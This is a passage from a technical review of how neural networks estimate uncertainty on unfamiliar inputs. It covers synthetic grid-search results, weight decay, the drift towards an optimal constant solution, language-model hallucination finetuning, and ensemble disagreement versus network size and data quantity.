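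An ensemble of such networks could easily give moderate estimates. A leftover random slope of 0.1 per unit produces a logit gap of 85 at a distance of 850, so each member would assign almost all its probability to one class. But the members' slopes would point in different directions, so their average prediction could still be moderate. More training would give the members a common pattern and remove much of the disagreement. This could plausibly explain some of the grid's moderate ensembles, but the published averages can't confirm it.

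### Results for the other methods

Conflictual loss gave high OOD uncertainty only sporadically, at some settings, and Grefsrud and colleagues found the results too variable to detect unusual inputs reliably. The lowest bias weight, 0.1, gave the smallest Wasserstein distance, and the form of the loss may explain this. Let ν be the true frequency of class 1 and let the invented label count β times as much as the real one. A member biased towards class 1 then minimises its expected loss at (ν + β)/(1 + β), and a member with the opposite bias at ν/(1 + β). For a true frequency of 0.9 and β = 0.1, the two estimates are 0.91 and 0.82, with an average of 0.86. With β = 0.5, they are 0.93 and 0.60, with an average of 0.77. A strong bias therefore worsens calibration even if training succeeds completely. The poor calibration score then results from the chosen loss, so describing the network as badly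 trained would be misleading.

The dropout rate hardly mattered, except in the smallest networks, where higher rates lowered accuracy and increased the Wasserstein distance. With 20 nodes and a rate of 0.5, only ten nodes on average remain active in each run. High OOD uncertainty appeared sporadically here too, mainly in small networks, and those networks did worst on held-out data. This is the clearest case in the grid for treating moderate estimates as a sign of poor training.

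With evidential learning, by contrast, the small and large networks varied widely in accuracy and calibration, while the medium network did well with any annealing coefficient. The average OOD probability was close to 1 on dataset A, though it did not always reach it, and was more extreme on dataset B. OOD uncertainty was still close to zero in most cases, even for several poorly trained networks.

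The method's formulas allow this combination. The network turns each logit f into evidence e = ln(1 + exp(f)) and adds 1 to get α. For two classes, the estimate and its standard deviation are

m = α₁ / (α₁ + α₂) and √(m(1 − m) / (α₁ + α₂ + 1)).

For large positive logits, the evidence is almost equal to the logit. If the two logits grow as 0.3r and 0.1r with distance r, the estimate is 0.74 at 100 units and 0.75 at 1,000, because it depends on the ratio of the two amounts of evidence. The standard deviation falls from 0.07 to 0.02, because the total evidence keeps growing. The network's output therefore becomes increasingly certain of a moderate probability at points where it has no data. This result follows from the slopes whether or not training succeeded.

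In the grid search, most networks that gave moderate uncertainty estimates on OOD points had learned their task badly. But poorly trained networks did not reliably give moderate estimates, and several of the evidential ones showed almost no uncertainty. A moderate estimate from a network like these is therefore a good reason to check the network's accuracy and calibration, but users can infer very little about either from an extreme estimate.

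### Why weight decay seemed not to matter

Too much weight decay can flatten a network's logits and make its estimates moderate. Yet Grefsrud and colleagues found that weight decay had no major influence, and they fixed it at 0.01 for their main experiment, which compared the methods at selected settings. They don't explain why it had so little effect, but their settings suggest that the decay had too little time to act.

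According to the documentation page PyTorch's *AdamW*, which describes the algorithm in the software library that the study used, each step multiplies a weight by

1 − learning rate × weight decay

and then makes the change that reduces the loss. The longest possible training run in the grid used 2,000 points in batches of 256, giving eight steps per epoch and 1,600 steps in 200 epochs. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, decay alone would leave 0.9999^1600 = 0.85 of a weight, a reduction of about 15%. The table gives the reduction for every pair of values.

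| Learning rate | Decay 0.001 | Decay 0.01 | Decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 1.6% | 15% | 80% |

These are upper limits, because most training sets allowed fewer steps, early stopping could end training much sooner, and the loss pushes useful weights back up between reductions. Only one of the nine pairs could shrink the weights drastically, and it has the learning rate least suited to large networks.

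Small reductions compound across layers. The medium network has four sets of weights between its inputs and its logits. If every weight shrank by 15% and the biases had no effect, the logit gap would fall by nearly half. At a distance of 850, a gap of 85 would shrink to about 45, which is still far too large for a moderate estimate. To keep the probability between 10% and 90% at that distance, the slope would have to fall from 0.1 to below 0.0026. Such a slope raises a class probability from 50% to only 52% over 30 units. Weight decay strong enough to flatten the whole network that much would therefore ruin its fit to most data.

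Wang and Aitchison describe the same process as a moving average, in which the final weights average recent updates over about 1/(learning rate × weight decay) steps. For a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, this is 10,000 steps, over six times the longest run in the grid. In their image experiments, they started from the same learning rate and tried decays from 0.001 to 1,000. They found that the best averaging time, counted in epochs, stayed roughly constant as the training set grew, so smaller training sets needed stronger decay. With 10,000 points in batches of 2,048, an averaging time of 20 epochs would require a decay of 10, which is 100 times the largest value in the grid. Twenty epochs is only an illustration, since nobody has established the best figure for these synthetic data.

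Other experiments suggest that testing a wider range of weight decay could matter. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) varied weight decay in a model that estimates uncertainty from intensive-care records. Values from 0.0001 to 0.01 gave the best in-distribution performance, but values from 10 to 100 gave the best performance on OOD patients. This looks like the trade-off that the synthetic grid was too narrow to reveal. The comparison is loose because the same decay value can have different effects in different models and training algorithms. The OOD patients also had outcomes to predict, so good performance on them involved more than giving moderate estimates.

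Fellaji and colleagues repeated their image experiments without weight decay and got somewhat worse results overall. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) found no clear trend in OOD calibration error across weight decay values in large image models. That study measured calibration under changed conditions, not on objects that belong to none of the classes. The synthetic grid's null result may apply only to mild weight decay over short training runs.

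### How far the grid supports the conclusion

The argument depends heavily on the words "tend to". Grefsrud and colleagues don't report how many networks with moderate OOD uncertainty fell below 70%, or how OOD uncertainty correlates with accuracy or Wasserstein distance. The tendency would still hold if one in ten of these networks were accurate and well calibrated, but a practitioner would want to know which settings produced the exceptions.

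Depth and width increase together in the grid, so it cannot show whether a result for small networks comes from having one layer or from having 20 nodes. The grid also has no networks with between 81,000 and 28 million parameters, and no learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. Good accuracy and moderate OOD estimates might occur together in a narrow range within these gaps. Such combinations are probably uncommon among ReLU networks on this task, but the grid does not rule them out.

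The choice of OOD points also made moderate estimates difficult to produce. At 100 units, a logit slope below about 0.022 keeps the probability between 10% and 90%. But the grid's charts cover only points at 700 to 1,000 units, where the slope must be seven to ten times smaller. The main experiment included points at 80 to 120 units, and the chosen ReLU networks were no more uncertain there than on ordinary data, but that experiment tested only the settings the researchers had selected.

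An average can also look moderate when every estimate behind it is extreme. The OOD points lie in five directions from the centre. If an ensemble gives class 1 a probability of 1 in three directions and 0 in the other two, its average probability is 0.6. The uncertainty charts would reveal this case, because the average uncertainty would be zero. But an ensemble that is fairly uncertain in every direction can look the same on those charts as one that is very uncertain in two directions and certain in three. That difference matters to a user who needs a warning about one particular input.

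Training stopped when the loss had not fallen for 20 epochs. Grefsrud and colleagues acknowledge that this rule and their way of choosing settings favour networks with good overall calibration and ignore OOD performance. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) argues more broadly that choosing hyperparameters on held-out data favours a narrow range of weights, because a wider range includes some networks that fit the familiar data less well. On unfamiliar inputs, the wider range would better reflect what the data leave uncertain. The paper also argues that weight decay makes the members of an ensemble more alike.

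The intensive-care experiments suggest the same thing, since *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* reports that early stopping worsened the OOD loss of its uncertainty methods. But the synthetic study's charts include badly chosen settings as well as good ones, so if many settings had combined high accuracy with high OOD uncertainty, they should have appeared there even though nobody was selecting for them. Early stopping remains a more serious limitation because it affected every network in the grid.

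Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their datasets and methods. Two further experiments in the paper show that the link between moderate uncertainty estimates and poor training can weaken when the network or the data changes.

### Changing ReLU to tanh

Grefsrud and colleagues repeated the main experiment with tanh networks, whose logits cannot grow without limit. Far from the data, the estimated probabilities settled at around 0.8 instead of 1, and the uncertainties were no longer zero.

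On dataset B, uncertainty rose strongly with distance for the ordinary and conflictual ensembles once they had at least 1,000 training points, apparently with no loss of accuracy. This result is therefore a counterexample to the idea that only bad training produces OOD uncertainty. It is a better counterexample than any in the grid because the change in behaviour came from the activation function.

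However, the improvement was unreliable. On dataset A, the two kinds of ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout showed no distinct rise in uncertainty. Evidential networks did, but their estimates varied wildly with direction, and on dataset B their behavior was unpredictable. Dropout did no better on dataset B than on A. Even the successful ensembles did not reach a probability of 0.5, and at 80 to 120 units they were much less uncertain than the two Bayesian methods the study used for comparison. One was a Gaussian process, which averages over many smooth functions that fit the data, and the other was a Dirichlet process mixture model, which describes the inputs as a mixture of clusters.

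The probability depends on direction because of how tanh works. Each unit in the first layer defines a straight line through the two-dimensional input space. Far from the line, the unit outputs almost exactly 1 on one side and −1 on the other. A point moving outwards in most directions soon gets far from every line, so the first layer's outputs stop changing, and so does the probability. In another direction, some units have the opposite sign, and the final probability can be quite different. The true class frequency in these datasets is the same in every direction, so the variation comes from the placement of the lines rather than the data.

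Tanh limits how extreme the logits can become, but it does not make the members of an ensemble disagree, and the ensemble is uncertain only if they do.

### Two identical classes

In the other experiment, both classes had the same distribution, so the features contained no information about the class and the long-run class frequency was 0.5 everywhere, including regions without training data. The study usually judges training by accuracy on new cases, but accuracy could not distinguish good networks from bad ones here. Every network got about 50% of new cases right, whether it output 0.5 or 0.99 for every input.

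The loss still distinguishes the two networks. The first always answers 0.5 and has an average cross-entropy of 0.69, the minimum, while the second always answers 0.99 and has 2.31. The Wasserstein distance also distinguishes them, at zero for the first and 0.49 for the second. The first network is perfectly trained for this task, even though it ignores its input. On this task, a moderate estimate far from the data is correct, and an extreme one comes from learning a pattern that does not exist.

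A probability of 0.5 would not be enough to show that a method recognises unfamiliar inputs, because the estimate should also be 0.5 near the centre. Only the uncertainty should rise with distance from the centre. Grefsrud and colleagues found that only the Dirichlet process mixture model gave high uncertainty on OOD points. It was also the only method in the study that modelled where the inputs lie as well as their class.

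The Gaussian process probably failed for a different reason than the neural networks did. Its uncertainty far from the data depends on an overall scale, which is fitted to the training set. If the classes don't differ anywhere, the best-fitting scale is small, so the uncertainty is small at every distance.

For neural networks, chance patterns are a likely explanation. Logistic regression, the simplest classifier with a linear logit gap, shows how large their effect can be. With two equally common, identical classes, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 2/(s√N), where s is the spread of the feature and N is the number of training points. For a spread of 10 units and 250 points, this is 0.013. A slope of that size barely changes the predictions within the data, but at 850 units it produces a logit gap of about 11 and a probability above 0.9999. With 10,000 points, the standard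 error is 0.002 and the probability at 850 units is 0.85. Retraining logistic regression from different random weights would give the same slope, since its loss has a single minimum. Every member of an ensemble of such models would therefore reproduce the same chance pattern, even though each had fitted its training data as well as a model of its kind can.

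## Well-trained networks that become moderate on unfamiliar images and text

The synthetic grid search used points with only two features, whereas a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, one for each colour value of each pixel. Networks often behave quite differently on such inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions on images and text tend to drift towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. They used standard networks and conventional training settings, so poor training is an unlikely explanation.

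### The best guess without an input

Kang and colleagues call this prediction the optimal constant solution. For training labels y₁ to y_N and a loss L, it is the fixed output c that minimises

(1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ).

Its value depends on the loss.

| Loss | Network's output | Optimal constant solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | Each class's share of the training labels |
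| Squared error | A number | The average training label |
| Gaussian likelihood | A mean and a standard deviation | The mean and standard deviation of the training labels |

The Gaussian likelihood loss is for numerical labels. The network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss for a label y is ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². If the training labels are the ages 20, 40 and 60, the optimal constant solution is a mean of 40 with a standard deviation of 16.3, while under squared error it is 40.

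In classification, the optimal constant solution is a moderate estimate only if the classes are fairly balanced. If 99% of the training fish are female, that solution is a 99% probability of female, so a network whose output moved towards it would give an extreme estimate for a five-metre fish.

### Measuring the drift

Kang and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets and one dataset of Amazon reviews, with five runs for each. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small Transformer. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from other countries, and reviews by other users.

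A test set's OOD score measures how unfamiliar it is compared with the training data. A separate, simple classifier is trained to tell the two sets apart, and the score is the average probability it gives to the correct answer on the test set's inputs. A score of 0.5 means the two sets look alike, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly.

They then measured how far the network's predictions were from the optimal constant solution. For squared error, they used the average squared difference. For the other losses, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With ten equally common classes, this divergence is 2.22 for a prediction that gives one class 99% probability and divides the rest evenly. It falls to 0.75 if that class gets 60%, and to 0 for an even split.

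Predictions were generally closer to the optimal constant solution on test sets with higher OOD scores. The trend was fairly consistent across all three losses, the different architectures, and both image and text inputs.

The evidence from text is weaker than that from images. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have moved the average towards the constant. The distances are also averages over whole test sets, so some inputs may still have received extreme estimates.

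Similar networks perform well at their tasks. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, trained an 18-layer network that classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The entropy of its predictions separated those images from four other image collections with an AUROC of 0.857. However, neither study compared good and bad training settings, so neither shows whether badly trained networks would have been even more moderate.

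### Why shrinking outputs are not enough

In classification, a simpler explanation for the drift could be that all the logits shrink towards zero on unfamiliar inputs. Softmax then gives every class the same probability, which is also the optimal constant solution when the classes are equally common.

The Gaussian networks make it possible to tell these explanations apart. Kang and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits, treating the digit from 0 to 9 as a numerical label. As they rotated the digits further, the predicted variance rose and the predictions approached the optimal constant solution, which has a standard deviation of about 2.9 if the ten digits are equally common. If the network's outputs had merely shrunk, a standard deviation of, say, 0.2 for a clearly written digit would have moved towards 0, and the network would have become more certain.

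This argument assumes that the network outputs the standard deviation itself, as in the paper's notation. If it output its logarithm instead, shrinking that output to zero would also raise the standard deviation, but only to 1.

### How the input loses its influence

After training, a layer's weight matrix typically responds strongly to a few combinations of features and weakly to the rest. Suppose a unit computes 3h₁ + 0.1h₂ from two features. A familiar input with features (2, 0.2) produces 6.02, while an unfamiliar one with features (0.2, 2) produces only 0.8, although its feature vector is just as long. If several layers weaken the unfamiliar input's signal in this way, little of it reaches the output, and the biases largely determine the prediction.

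Kang and colleagues observed this in a four-layer network for digits and a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, a smaller share of each feature vector lay in the weight matrix's main directions. The product of weights and features also shrank in the later layers, and the effect grew from layer to layer. They then calculated the network's output with all the features at a late layer set to zero, leaving only the biases, and found that it closely matched the optimal constant solution. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same pattern on sketches and artistic renditions.

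*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) also reports that unfamiliar inputs have smaller features, and relates this to the effect of training on familiar ones. Training gathers the features of each class into a cluster and pushes the clusters away from zero and from each other, while the features of unfamiliar inputs tend to stay closer to zero. On this account, training produces the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

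A network that has barely begun to learn can give the same constant. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) showed that networks first learn the optimal constant solution and only later learn to distinguish inputs. An undertrained network therefore gives roughly this prediction even for familiar inputs, whereas a well-trained one gives it mainly for unfamiliar inputs.

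### What the theory assumes

Kang and colleagues also analysed the mechanism mathematically for two-class ReLU networks without biases. They assumed that training proceeds in infinitely small steps and that the network fits every training example with a margin, meaning that y·f(x) is at least some positive number γ, where y is the example's label (−1 or +1) and f(x) is the network's output.

They proved that, with enough data, the average size of the features of familiar inputs has a lower bound that grows with γ. They also proved that if a smaller network can fit the data, training a deeper and wider one leads to weight matrices that respond almost entirely to a single direction. If an unfamiliar input's features have almost no component in that direction at even one layer, the final output is small. In this theory, moderate estimates follow from successful training, because fitting the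 data produces large features for familiar inputs and training to convergence makes the weight matrices selective.

Kang and colleagues hypothesise that unfamiliar features miss the favoured direction. Their measurements support this, but the proof does not show it.

The match with the optimal constant solution also depends on the class balance among the examples with the smallest margin. When the theory includes a bias in the last layer, the bias is proportional to the sum of these examples' labels. For a balanced dataset the bias should be zero, and it is zero if, say, 15 of 30 such examples belong to each class. If 20 of the 30 belong to the positive class, the bias favours that class even though the dataset is balanced.

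The margin assumption fails for the main synthetic datasets in the grid search because their classes overlap heavily. A network that fitted every training label in these datasets would be badly overfitted. The theory therefore doesn't predict that a network trained well on them will give moderate estimates.

### Direction and distance

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence almost always approaches 1 as an input is scaled up indefinitely. This is compatible with the drift towards a constant because the two results concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Scaling moves an input farther out in the same direction, while replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a lorry mainly changes the direction of the features.

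A simplified formula from Pearce and colleagues separates the two effects. Let r be the length of the feature vector in the last hidden layer and θ its angle to the weights of the leading class. If the weight vectors of the K classes have length 1 and are evenly spread, the confidence is roughly

1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−r·(1/(K − 1) + cos θ))).

The table gives invented examples for ten classes.

| Input | r | cos θ | Confidence |
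|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| Unfamiliar, equally long features | 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Unfamiliar, features half as long | 5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| The previous input, magnified tenfold | 50 | 0.5 | above 0.9999 |

With only two features, the most obvious way to create an unfamiliar input is to scale up the values of a training example, and the OOD points in the grid search lay far outside the data. Pixel values are limited, so unfamiliar photographs have to differ in other ways. Pearce and colleagues add that a network with two inputs can do little feature extraction. An image network learns to respond mostly to particular patterns and very little to anything else.

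They tested this filtering by training a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, then giving it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence looked noisy but contained recognisable traces of the digits.

Pearce and colleagues also fixed the last layer's weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three kinds of digit. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing was high only when the class weights were evenly spread or free to adapt. The other arrangements also had a higher training loss, so in this experiment the networks that separated digits from clothing better also fit the training data better, even though accuracy was about the same.

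Rocha and colleagues discuss both regimes. They give three reasons why the output drifts to a constant: softmax outputs cannot grow without limit, normalisation layers bound the values inside the network, and distant high-dimensional inputs leave little but the biases to determine the output. But the limit on softmax outputs cannot explain moderate estimates, because a probability of 1 is within that limit.

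Normalisation doesn't seem necessary for images either. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in digit and CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither. It may matter more when there are few features. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins from nine features, and tested them on proteins larger than any in the training data. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation among the large proteins, compared with 31% for networks without it, which made more extreme predictions. On proteins of familiar size, the two kinds of network performed almost equally well, explaining 60% and 58%.

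High dimension may also help by itself. Ziomek and colleagues proved unlimited growth for training sets whose inputs all point in broadly similar directions. This condition is unlikely to hold in very high dimensions, where most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles.

### Unfamiliar inputs that keep networks confident

Kang and colleagues altered digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Predictions on these adversarial images were farther from the optimal constant solution than those on ordinary digits, and the features were larger in every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the method aligns the images with the network's weights.

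An ordinary corruption can have the same effect. In networks that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the image, moved them away from it and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, so the noise strengthened a signal they already used.

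Later work has found more exceptions. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) generates images that are far from the training data but that networks still classify confidently. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) shows that ordinary classifiers are very confident on some unfamiliar inputs, including random noise, and proposes extra training to reduce that confidence.

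Familiar and unfamiliar images can also produce the same features in the last layer. Pearce and colleagues estimated how much this overlap contributes to poor OOD detection. Using entropy as the score, their networks averaged an AUROC of 0.884 over five image datasets, which is 0.116 short of perfect. They attributed 0.074 of the gap to overlapping features and 0.042 to the way softmax converts features into confidence. If the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap completely, no score computed from them can tell the images apart, however moderate the estimates are.

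### Language models and tables

In language models, the constant can depend on a small part of the training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2 7B, a model already trained on a broad collection of text. They finetuned it (trained it further) on the narrower task of answering questions. They classed a question as unfamiliar if the original model answered it badly.

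In one experiment, two models were finetuned on multiple-choice questions. For both models, the correct answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The target answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over all four letters for the first model, but were half B and half C for the second. Both models favoured the correct answer on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C. The target answers to the unfamiliar finetuning questions therefore determined how moderate the estimates became.

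In a second experiment, which used trivia questions, one model learned to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar finetuning questions. At test time, it gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. Another model learned from the same number of "I don't know" answers, but these were not limited to unfamiliar questions, and its behaviour did not vary with familiarity.

Models for tabular data also provide indirect evidence. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studies prior-fitted networks, which learn from millions of synthetic datasets and can then classify rows of a new table without further training. Its method for detecting harmful shifts relies on the model being less certain about its answers on shifted data, which makes those answers easier to change. The paper's main theorem covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten benchmarks checked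 met its condition. Even so, the effect on training that the theorem relies on had the predicted sign on nine of the ten.

### When a moderate constant leads to a bad decision

A drift towards the optimal constant solution helps users only if the constant leads to a sensible action. Kang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding an option to abstain. A correct classification earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0.

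An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy has an optimal constant solution of 10% for each class, which is as moderate as possible. It still chose its most probable class, because abstaining was never the correct label in training. When it can only guess, it earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points.

Kang and colleagues trained another network with squared error to predict the reward for each action, and chose the action with the highest prediction. The network's optimal constant solution is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains as its predictions approach these values.

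On four image datasets, the reward predictor and the ordinary classifier earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often and its advantage grew, while the classifier almost never abstained. Because the two performed similarly on familiar images, a difference in how well they had learned the original task is unlikely to explain the result.

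The ordinary classifier's probabilities could still have been useful with a different decision rule. Choosing a class that has probability p of being correct earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.8, so a user could abstain whenever confidence was below 80%. For comparison, Kang and colleagues included a classifier that used the best threshold after temperature scaling on the unfamiliar images. But users rarely have labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs. Without this scaling, confidence might fall only from 99% to 85%, and the user would still act on a poorly founded estimate.

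The reward predictor's caution depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer lost only 0.1 points, a random guess would earn 0.01 on average, so the optimal constant solution would favour guessing. Kang and colleagues confirmed that the reward also matters in language models. A correct multiple-choice answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a random guess among four options loses only 1.75 on average. When abstaining had no penalty, the model increasingly abstained on them.

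They applied the same idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during finetuning. A standard reward model scored unfamiliar answers far too high. They trained a second model on data in which the unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores, so it gave unfamiliar answers low scores by default. Finetuning with the standard model produced biographies in which 53% of the facts were true, and using the second model raised this to 64%. For summaries of book and film plots, the share rose from 54% to 80%.

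With numerical predictions, a moderate constant can also hide a failure. Rocha and colleagues argue that a plausible mid-range value may be more dangerous than a diverging one, because it arouses less suspicion. If a network estimates the age of someone in a badly corrupted photograph as 900, users will notice the error, but they may well believe the training average of 40.

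## How network size and data quantity change measured uncertainty

In the synthetic grid search, high dropout uncertainty on OOD points came mainly from small networks, which also did worst on ordinary data. Either poor training or small size could explain that uncertainty. To tell the two apart, researchers need to vary size deliberately and check how well each network has learned its task. Most who have tried this measured how much the members of an ensemble disagree, rather than how moderate their average probability is.

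### Two requirements for epistemic uncertainty

Fellaji and colleagues argue that a good measure of epistemic uncertainty must meet two requirements. It should not rise when the training set grows (the data requirement), and it should not fall when the network grows (the size requirement). The data requirement follows from the idea that epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. The size requirement rests on the argument that a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways.

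Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, meets both. With p uncorrelated features, N training examples, noise variance σ² and a prior variance of σ₀² for each weight, the average epistemic variance is

p / (1/σ₀² + N/σ²).

If both variances are 1, 10 features and 99 examples give an uncertainty of 0.10. Doubling the number of features raises it to 0.20, while keeping 10 features and increasing the number of examples to 199 lowers it to 0.05.

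For classifiers, Fellaji and colleagues use mutual information, which is the entropy of the ensemble members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two members output 0.45 and 0.55, these entropies are 1 and 0.993 bits, so the mutual information is 0.007 bits. If they output 0.85 and 0.95, the entropies are 0.469 and 0.448 bits, so the mutual information is 0.021 bits. This is nearly three times as much, although the members differ by 0.1 in both cases. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives the general pattern for large samples, in which mutual information grows with the variance of the prediction, and a given variance increases it more when the true outcome is nearly certain.

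Fellaji and colleagues prove that mutual information meets the data requirement on average if it is computed with an exact Bayesian calculation. Ensembles and dropout only approximate that calculation, so if they break the requirement, the cause is the approximation and not mutual information itself. The theory gives less support to the size requirement, because the corresponding inequality compares a large model with a weighted average of many smaller ones, not with any particular small network.

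### Larger networks that disagree less

To test the requirements, Fellaji and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and photographs (CIFAR-10). The layer sizes ranged from 128 and 64 units in the smallest network to 2,048 and 1,024 in the largest. The training sets ranged from 0.5% to 100% of the available images (240 to 48,000 for MNIST). For SVHN and CIFAR-10, a pretrained image network first converted each image into features. Each ensemble had ten members.

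The table shows how often the average mutual information on test images fell from one training set size to the next larger one, and how often it rose from one network size to the next larger one. Each cell lists the results for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, in that order.

| Method | More data, less uncertainty | Larger network, more uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100%, 92%, 77% | 0%, 0%, 12% |
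| Evidential learning | 92%, 88%, 92% | 6%, 15%, 6% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 100%, 88%, 42% | 0%, 17%, 15% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100%, 97%, 98% | 96%, 98%, 100% |

Every method except the conflictual ensembles mostly showed the opposite of the trend required for network size. The methods met the data requirement more often, although ordinary ensembles violated it more than half the time on CIFAR-10.

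These results alone don't show that size was the cause. Fellaji and colleagues used the same learning rate for every network size on a given dataset, so some sizes may have trained better than others. They show accuracy for each size only in coloured charts. The figures they print, such as 93.5% for ordinary ensembles on MNIST, are averages over the whole sweep.

They also combined dropout with label smoothing, which trains a network on labels that mix the true class with a small share of all the others. Label smoothing is designed to make probabilities more moderate, yet average mutual information on MNIST fell from 0.067 to 0.040, because the smoothed labels pull every run towards the same even split. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 93.3% to 93.9%, but the AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing using mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.59. A change in training can therefore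 make probabilities more moderate and slightly improve accuracy while making disagreement much less useful for OOD detection.

### The uncertainty hole

In a companion paper, *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) looked more closely at large networks with little data, where both requirements lead us to expect the highest uncertainty. They trained ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as it should, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was low for large networks trained on few images, which is the "hole" of the title.

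The hole also appears in more complex networks. With an ensemble of ten 18-layer convolutional networks, uncertainty on CIFAR-10 test images rose as the training set grew to about a thousand images, then began to fall. Below that size, uncertainty was about the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images, so users could not use it to tell which answers to doubt.

Fellaji and Pennerath checked accuracy for every combination of network size and training-set size. With the training set fixed, larger networks were somewhat more accurate, and accuracy did not drop even at the largest sizes, so overfitting doesn't explain the larger networks' low uncertainty. The two conclude that accuracy and epistemic uncertainty are uncorrelated, but this is too strong for MNIST, where accuracy rose and uncertainty fell as networks grew.

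They then tested OOD detection, using clothing as the unfamiliar images for MNIST and house numbers for CIFAR-10. Average uncertainty was higher on clothing than on digits at every size, though in ensembles the difference shrank as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, detection worked well for large networks with plenty of data, but AUROC fell below 0.5 in the hole and for small networks with large training sets. These small networks were less uncertain about house numbers than about the photographs they had learned to classify, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. The small networks were also less accurate than larger ones trained on the same images, so here too worse learning did not reliably produce higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

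### Making the members disagree

Fellaji and colleagues designed conflictual loss to fill the hole. Each member of their ensemble is assigned a different class and trained with invented labels that favour that class, which count a twentieth as much as the real labels. Without real data to outweigh the invented labels, the members would disagree as much as possible. Fellaji and colleagues expected the loss to restore the data requirement. It also restored the size requirement, which they did not expect and have no explanation for.

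| Average over the sweep | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, ordinary | 0.014 | 0.079 | 0.102 |
| Mutual information, conflictual | 0.245 | 0.427 | 0.507 |
| Accuracy, ordinary | 93.5% | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Accuracy, conflictual | 93.9% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| OOD AUROC, ordinary | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| OOD AUROC, conflictual | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Uncertainty rose by a factor of 5 to 17 without any loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that high uncertainty doesn't require poor training. But separation hardly changed on two of the three datasets.

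Some of the extra uncertainty isn't due to a lack of data. The invented labels increase in proportion to the real ones, so adding data doesn't reduce their relative influence. Suppose an input certainly belongs to one of ten classes. With unlimited data and perfect training, the member assigned to that class gives the class a probability of 1. Each of the other nine members gives it 1/1.05, or 0.952, and the remaining 0.048 to its own assigned class. The mutual information is then about 0.10 with natural logarithms, even though nothing remains to be learned about this input. This meets the data requirement, which is only that uncertainty must not rise.

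Grefsrud and colleagues found high OOD uncertainty only sporadically with the same method, perhaps because the two studies used different tests. Conflictual loss attaches each invented label to a real training input, so, like ordinary loss, it has no term for inputs far from the data. If the two kinds of member in the earlier two-class example give their outputs of 0.91 and 0.82 at the edge of the data, their logit gaps there are 2.3 and 1.5. If both gaps keep rising by 0.1 per unit of distance, they exceed 86 at a distance of 850, and all the members output almost exactly 1. Photographs of house numbers are not this far from the data, so the members' different preferences can still affect the result.

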